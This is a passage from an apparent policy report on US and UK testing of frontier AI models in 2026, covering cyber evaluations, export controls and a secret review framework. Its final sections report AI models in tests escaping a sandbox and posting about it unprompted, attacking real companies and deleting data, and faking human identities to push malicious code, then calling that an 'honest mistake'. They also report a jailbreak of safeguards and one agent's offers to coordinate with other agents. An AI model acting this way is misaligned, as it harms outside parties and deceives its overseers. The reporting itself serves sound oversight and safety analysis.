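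The same skill would help criminals and hostile governments, so Anthropic decided against a general release. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

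No government required Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, did not require it either. A less cautious company could have sold the same model to anyone, and American officials would have had no clear legal power to stop the launch. Officials had heard for years that a model might one day be this dangerous, and when one was developed, they depended on the developer's judgement.

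The risk also began six weeks before the announcement, on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff started using an early version after a 24-hour internal review. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed-off computer and send the researcher a message. It did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites. Anthropic admitted that it had not understood how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them. This supports the British institute's argument for testing models during development, since a government test timed to the launch would have come too late to cover those six weeks.

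### What UK AISI found

Anthropic gave the model to several outside groups, including government organisations, which tested it for cyber abilities, help with weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. UK AISI published its cyber results the week after the announcement.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Older public tests had become too easy to be useful. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from a public set of 40, and the model solved every one on every attempt. American testers had scored o1 at 45% in 2024 on what was apparently the same set.

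Such tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to link many steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called "The Last Ones", a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt by a model had a limit of 100 million tokens.

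Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the part of the range that simulates ordinary office computing, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

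The institute then received and tested a later version of the same model. The table combines the April results with those in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

| Model | Finished the corporate network | Finished the industrial system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | No |
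| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No success reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Each version had only ten attempts, so the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. The later version's completion of the industrial range is better evidence that it was stronger, since no model had finished that range before.

GPT-5.5's score led some people to conclude that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes much of this to differences between two versions of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was very close to the early version, but Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners the stronger one. UK AISI's first round, which it had presented as a test before deployment, had therefore measured a weaker model than the partners received. The institute concluded that later versions of one model can change its estimates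 as much as a new release can. A government that tests only once, on whichever version is ready, may easily miss such changes.

Both ranges were easier than a well-run company's network. They had no human defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers also gave it access to the network and told it to attack. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks on its own. The institute could not tell how the model would do against good defences. But the scores were still rising when the models reached the token limit, so an attacker with more time and money would probably have done better on the same networks.

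The institute also estimates the longest tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than even the faster trend predicted. The institute could not tell by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks every time, even with a much tighter token limit. Six tasks are also too few to support a precise trend. The institute began building harder ranges with active defences.

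Some critics called Anthropic's restrictions overblown or a publicity move, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview with ten experts and called it a major advance, but found that GPT-5.5, given more time, often did as well or better for less money. That is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it makes the problem more urgent for governments, because one company's restraint achieves little if a rival's model can do nearly the same work.

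### The White House considers vetting

The Trump administration had treated oversight of AI mainly as a threat to American leadership. On 4 May, the New York Times reported that it was considering an executive order on testing new models before release. White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to have early access to new models but no power to block them.

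Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) described the plan as modelled on Britain's approach, with officials checking that new releases met safety standards. Britain's institute does not do this, and it declines to certify models as safe. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, went further and suggested that companies should release future models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). No American agency had a power over AI models comparable to the FDA's power to refuse to approve a drug.

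Mythos was not the only reason for the change, though it probably added urgency. A source told Axios that, before the model appeared, the White House's cyber office had been working on a plan for the Pentagon to lead security tests of AI for government use (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). The administration had also promised in July 2025 to work with companies on testing for national security risks.

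It also put the government in an awkward position. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. By early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass that designation and use Anthropic's new models.

### The agreements of 5 May

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so five leading developers had agreed to government testing. Meta and Amazon, which had attended the Bletchley summit, were not among them.

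CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Neither the spokesperson nor the announcement explained which terms had changed.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* summarises the arrangements without reproducing the agreements themselves:

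| Subject | What NIST announced | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests before and after a model's release | How long before a launch the centre receives the model |
| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether they have to |
| Classified work | The agreements support testing in classified settings | Where copies of the model are kept, who guards them and when they are deleted |
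| Other agencies | Their experts may join tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security | Whether an agency may use a model for anything except testing |
| Results | Sharing of information and "voluntary product improvements" | Whether the public sees the findings, and what follows from a bad one |

The signed documents may settle some of these points. If they don't, the most worrying omission is the lack of rules for handling copies of models. A version of Mythos without safeguards would be a powerful hacking tool, and American intelligence agencies conduct hacking operations. Classified testing may also require a developer to put its model on government computers, where the company can't monitor how officials use it. A developer would want firm limits on that use before handing over a model, and the public should want them too.

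The problem of 2024 remains because there is no published deadline. The announcement does not prevent another test as short as the week that the American testers had with Claude Opus 4.6. NIST stressed that the agreements were flexible enough to keep up with progress in AI. Flexibility is sensible for choosing tests, but a minimum testing period would not have made the agreements less adaptable.

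NIST reported that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, but not how many covered each developer, how deep they went, or how often a company changed a model as a result. The public could read only a few of the reports. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports of the same instruction with the White House.

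The May agreements brought in more developers but gave the testers no more power over a release. The agreements are voluntary, so the developer still decides what to do about a bad result, as in August 2024.

### Microsoft explains itself, Google and xAI do not

Microsoft was the only one of the three new signatories to publish a case for the agreements. It argued that it could do many kinds of testing itself, but that testing for threats to national security or to the public at large "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments". Its reason was that bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI, and the agencies they work with, have technical and security expertise that companies lack.

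The argument is strongest for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. It is weaker for hacking, where private firms such as XBOW also have expertise. The argument supports cooperation but not any particular rule about releases. Microsoft's post does not mention testing before a release, and the company's commitment to that appears only in NIST's announcement. Microsoft described joint research, with shared datasets and methods, on how to probe models for unexpected behaviour and misuse, and compared this to testing a car's airbags and brakes.

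Microsoft also signed an agreement with Britain, which AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* confirmed on the same day. It covers methods for testing dangerous abilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* called the British agreement similar to the American one, but the published accounts suggest that it is weaker. Microsoft said both agreements included work to test its frontier models, but neither Microsoft nor UK AISI said that the institute would receive those models before their release.

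Google declined to comment to Reuters, and xAI did not immediately respond. Google's silence is easier to interpret because of its record on government testing. Google DeepMind gave the British institute early access in 2024 and signed a research agreement with it in December 2025, as listed on AISI's *Blog*. Google had also asked the White House for tests led by the Commerce Department, which is roughly what the May agreement provided. xAI had said much less about government testing. It had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code but did not publicly explain what access it would offer CAISI or why it had agreed.

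### The announcement disappears

CAISI took the announcement down on Friday 8 May, three days after publishing it. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the reason was "sensitivity" at the White House. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that by the following Monday the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general website. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that CAISI staff had orders to delete the page but did not know why.

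The most likely explanation is a dispute over who should run the tests. The national cyber director had proposed a new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating if those agencies led the work, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. A third group, close to the industry, feared that any regulation would slow American companies.

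Commerce had the better argument about who should lead testing. Intelligence agencies know a great deal about cyberattacks, but as Uren noted, the National Security Agency is not the obvious choice to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The May agreements already let experts from other agencies take part and allowed for classified tests, so the government could use the intelligence agencies' knowledge without putting them in charge. Google also had its own reason to prefer a civilian tester, since few governments would accept an intelligence agency's results under Google's "test once, run everywhere" proposal.

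The agreements remained in effect after the page was deleted. CAISI continued to test models, and Microsoft, Google and xAI made no public statement about the removal, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. But CAISI's authority was now in doubt. A draft executive order would have given it a formal mandate. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying he worried that the order could weaken America's lead in AI. Twelve days later, he signed a voluntary scheme.

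## June to August 2026: a voluntary review order, export limits and an unpublished framework

The order that Trump declined to sign on 21 May would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful AI models before their public release. Technology companies had wanted to cut that to 14 days, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). The draft also ruled out any mandatory licence or approval, but that did not satisfy David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Sacks reportedly called Trump on the morning of the planned signing and warned that the order would slow American companies in their race with China. Officials had believed Sacks supported the order. He had begun to object only the night before, arguing that a voluntary review could one day become compulsory.

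Sacks had argued on his podcast that month that government approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, but OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5, which had nearly matched an early version of Mythos Preview in British tests.

The role of other executives is less certain. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied having any influence and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta gave a similar account of Zuckerberg's conversation. One of Axios' sources thought Trump declined mainly because he "just hates regulation".

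The industry was divided. OpenAI supported the order, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also favoured voluntary vetting. Some people in the industry had practical objections. They did not understand why the Treasury would have a leading role in finding security flaws in models, and they asked whether a company that gave its model to Washington for 90 days could still share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. The second question mattered a good deal to Britain's institute, but the order Trump eventually signed did not settle it.

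### What Section 3 of the order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) said it was not immediately clear how much the order differed from the abandoned draft, but the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30.

Much of the order concerns the defence of government networks and other important computer systems. Section 3 deals with new models. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up an arrangement with five parts:

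1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber abilities. They consult White House offices and NIST.
2. The NSA's director decides what makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
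4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order's 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to other partners. Many news reports described it as a period before public release, which may come much later. Under the order's terms, the government could have had Mythos Preview before the companies in Project Glasswing did. The order sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply.

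The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping with biological weapons or at deceiving its developers would not qualify on those grounds. The order does not name CAISI, and the centre's parent agency, NIST, has only an advisory role.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that they might not know in advance whether a model met a secret threshold, and that foreign developers might hesitate to submit their models to an American spy agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already hold security clearances and do not depend on developers for money. Adding an assessor would use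 up some of the 30 days, but it would let someone outside the NSA look for errors in the tests while keeping them secret.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot use it as the legal basis for a licence. Section 5 of the order expressly preserves the powers that agencies already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

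### The export limits on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards.

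At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed an export licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, even inside the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

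The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, reported that they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

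Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

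Anthropic later repeated the Amazon test on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other people could repeat the comparison. If it is right, the export limits did not keep this particular ability from anyone.

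The administration blamed Anthropic's behaviour as well as the flaw. A senior official told FOX Business that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns, and that this had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which described a letter that arrived without details of the problem. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether officials had first invited Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily, and whether other models had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

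### A weak legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to chipmakers about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

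Lutnick cited two powers in the letter. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that foreign military intelligence services might use. He warned that such services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That fear is reasonable for a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, but it does not explain why a Canadian customer, or a British engineer at Anthropic, needed a licence.

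A more basic legal problem was also that using Fable 5 may not count as an export, because customers exchange text with the model and never receive the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none.

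The government's best reply is probably that a foreign company could obtain some of the technology without seeing the files through distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training a copy on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and finds it weak, because the export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from the program to its source code.

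An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Anthropic, whose main product was offline, negotiated with officials instead of waiting for a ruling.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos 5. A group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could then use the model again. On 30 June he lifted the limits on both models, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day.

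In a letter to Anthropic, Lutnick named three conditions the company had agreed to meet. It would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick also warned that he could bring the limits back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, citing Reuters).

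Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised to give government testers earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help them. It also promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued work it had done with CAISI since 2024, but the promises were now tied to an export restriction that the government could reimpose.

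The technical fix was a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter. The public could not check Anthropic's account because CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments.

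Anthropic drew a further lesson, that companies and governments need a common way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft a scale based on four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker could do with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
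- How easily could someone discover it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first question. An official may disagree, but with a published scale, the two sides would have to say which answer they disputed.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were restricted, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the model would first go to a small group of partners at the government's request, The Information reported. The request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before launch.

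OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) stated that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, described a stricter arrangement, in which the government had to clear each customer first. OpenAI had also concluded that the model's cyber ability was below the level that the company's safety rules class as critical. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some pieces of an attack but did not build a complete attack by itself.

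OpenAI complied as the quickest way to a general release. But it said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had received a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

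GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not describe them, so it is impossible to tell whether the delay made the model safer or mainly reassured the officials who had asked for it. Altman also called government testing good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly.

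Google had less difficulty. It said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cyber model.

### The framework of August

The administration had meanwhile been turning Section 3 into a working procedure. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, cited a Financial Times report on 2 July that an announcement could come within a week, but none came in that time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

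The next day, officials showed the framework to a group of companies that included those three as well as Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Attendees could not scan or photograph it. Attendees then told reporters that the White House did not plan to publish it, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) first reported. The order had classified the cyber tests but not the framework. An official defended the decision not to publish, saying the government need not "broadcast" everything unclassified.

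Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people at the August meetings, many of whom were quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that week. The table separates their accounts from what has been confirmed in the order or by the White House.

| Subject | Confirmed | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a secret threshold for cyber ability | Closed models only, with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks |
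| Version tested | Nothing | As close as possible to the one the public will get |
| Length of access | Up to 30 days | A 30-day review |
| Security | Protection against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders | High-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model, and limits on employees' access |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director decides which models qualify | Officials from several agencies, with no single office in charge |
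| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | No known criteria |
| Reporting of incidents | Nothing | No process for telling the public |

The reported definition leaves two terms undefined, and it may be broader than the one in the order, since national security risks include more than cyberattacks. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). That may work for the three or four leading companies, but it is little help to a developer just behind them.

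The request for near-final versions lets testers examine nearly the same model and safeguards that customers will get. But it would not cover a model's early use inside the company, such as part of the six weeks when Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its announcement.

The limits on employees could help with this problem, depending on whose employees they cover, which Axios' report did not specify. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took the limits to mean that a developer's own staff would have restricted access during the review, which would be a substantial concession. But the reported rules on storage and logs could just as well be meant to control government staff who handle a company's model. Until someone publishes the text, this narrower reading is at least as likely.

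Exempting open-weight models is the framework's most questionable choice. A developer can repair or switch off a closed model after release but cannot take back an open one, so a review before release would be more useful for open models. The framework reportedly also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption on 5 August. The same day, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models, so the exemption may not last.

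Allied governments also don't know whether they count as trusted partners. Axios's sources could not say whether a foreign government could be one, the European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. If UK AISI does count, the American review could come up to 30 days before the British one. If it doesn't, companies may be unsure whether they can give British testers a covered model before release.

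The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials had told companies in August to expect a public event about it that month. Calls for openness had grown after models broke into outside systems during tests that summer, but the White House said only that it was still working with the industry on how to apply the framework. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists was still asking for public criteria for trusted partners.

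### Who accepted it and who objected

The companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan. They had good reason to, because the largest developers were already letting the government test their models and two of them had just seen the harm a dispute could do. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relied on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers did not care about.

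Smaller developers worried about the companies that had not taken part in the talks. People in the industry told Semafor that a firm cannot easily decide whether to accept terms it hasn't read. Developers of open models feared that if the government reviewed only closed models, customers might come to see those as officially approved and avoid the rest. Others thought exemption would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Both effects are possible, and customers who buy for banks or hospitals seem the most likely to care about a government review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework's text.

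The framework's secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about AI policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook to protect the public could not work if only technology companies knew what was in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge. Officials and their defenders justified the secrecy by citing national security and the need to keep revising the document.

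Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". A company that knew the exact tests could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. Knowing the deadlines, security rules and conditions for trusted partners would not help it do this.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, thought the label "voluntary" was misleading. He called the system a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly thought that a developer has no real room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*.

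### Whether "voluntary" is still the right word

Congress has passed no law requiring companies to submit models, and the order creates no penalty for declining. In that sense, the White House official was right to say that decisions about releases rest with the companies.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, made the voluntary review sound closer to a requirement. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that the Anthropic letter had gone out without a review by other departments, and said that none was necessary.

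No company is known to have refused a review and then lost its export rights. Anthropic had given the government access to Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the department still restricted the model three days after its release. In some ways this is worse for developers than a penalty for refusing a review, because cooperation did not protect the company. OpenAI's case is better evidence of pressure. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI accepted a delay that it openly disliked, although no legal order required it to.

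The threat also has limits. Its legal basis is doubtful, and a company willing to lose months of sales could challenge it in court. Export rules apply to foreigners, so a developer that could verify its customers' nationality might keep selling to Americans. Anthropic could not do this at short notice on a Friday evening, but a company that had prepared for such an order might be able to. Few developers would choose to test these limits, since most have foreign customers and many foreign employees.

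The American system is voluntary in law, but a company that declines cannot estimate the risk it is taking. European law imposes more duties but also gives developers more protection, because they can read the Commission's powers and the maximum fine in advance and can respond before the Commission fines them. Anthropic asked for a process set out in law because American developers have less protection, although such a process would let officials block releases, a power Congress has never granted them.

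The pressure probably makes companies more willing to hand over their models. It may also make them less open about the models' faults, as the threat of fines could in Europe. After June 2026, a company has to consider that a report of one weakness, possibly from a business partner, could take its main product offline for more than two weeks.

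## July to October 2026: tests that harmed outsiders and who answers for them

In June the American government restricted Anthropic's models because of what customers might do with them. In July developers and a government institute found that models had attacked outside organisations during hacking tests. Testers commonly use versions with reduced safeguards for this work. If such a model can also reach the internet, a mistake in the test can affect people who never agreed to take part.

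### The first cases

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's models had used an unknown software flaw to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. It found a fourth in August. On 9 September Anthropic reported that a search of about 481 million records had found no others as serious. The same outside partner had built the exercises in which all four incidents happened. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

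| Model | What it did | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | 30 July |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | 30 July |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | 30 July |
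| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it could not abort its task | 9 September |

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and had recklessly pursued its task.

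In September, Anthropic made an important correction to its July explanation, which had mostly blamed a faulty test environment, by also blaming the model it had trained. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists among the summer's incidents a 5 August Reuters report that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

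### The British test

Between 25 and 28 July, UK AISI's own testing went wrong. To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, the institute ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by Mythos 5, so they were not 19 separate attacks.

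In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, unrelated to the test, on the software-sharing site GitHub. The model created fake identities, wrote to the developers while posing as a human, and used a second account to vouch for its own code. An outside programmer examined the code safely and warned the project, and a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes, rejected the code. When reviewers pointed out the problem, the model called it an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

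One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Anthropic had found no such coordination in its own four incidents.

The institute found that some actions had limited effects outside the test, but it found no resulting harm. It admitted that "the margin between failure and success was narrow" in several cases and depended on people being alert. No technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable model.

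A mistake in the instructions probably contributed. In some runs, the network the model needed for the intended solution was wrongly listed as off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that the model tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with this error. The error cannot explain all the unauthorised actions, because the institute also saw them in some runs with correct instructions.

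### Two accounts of the same model

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) both appeared on 23 October. The two teams worked separately but shared their findings, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted records. The two reports agree on the basic facts. Anthropic counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its limits, and the institute counts ten because it includes the one GPT-5.6 Sol run.

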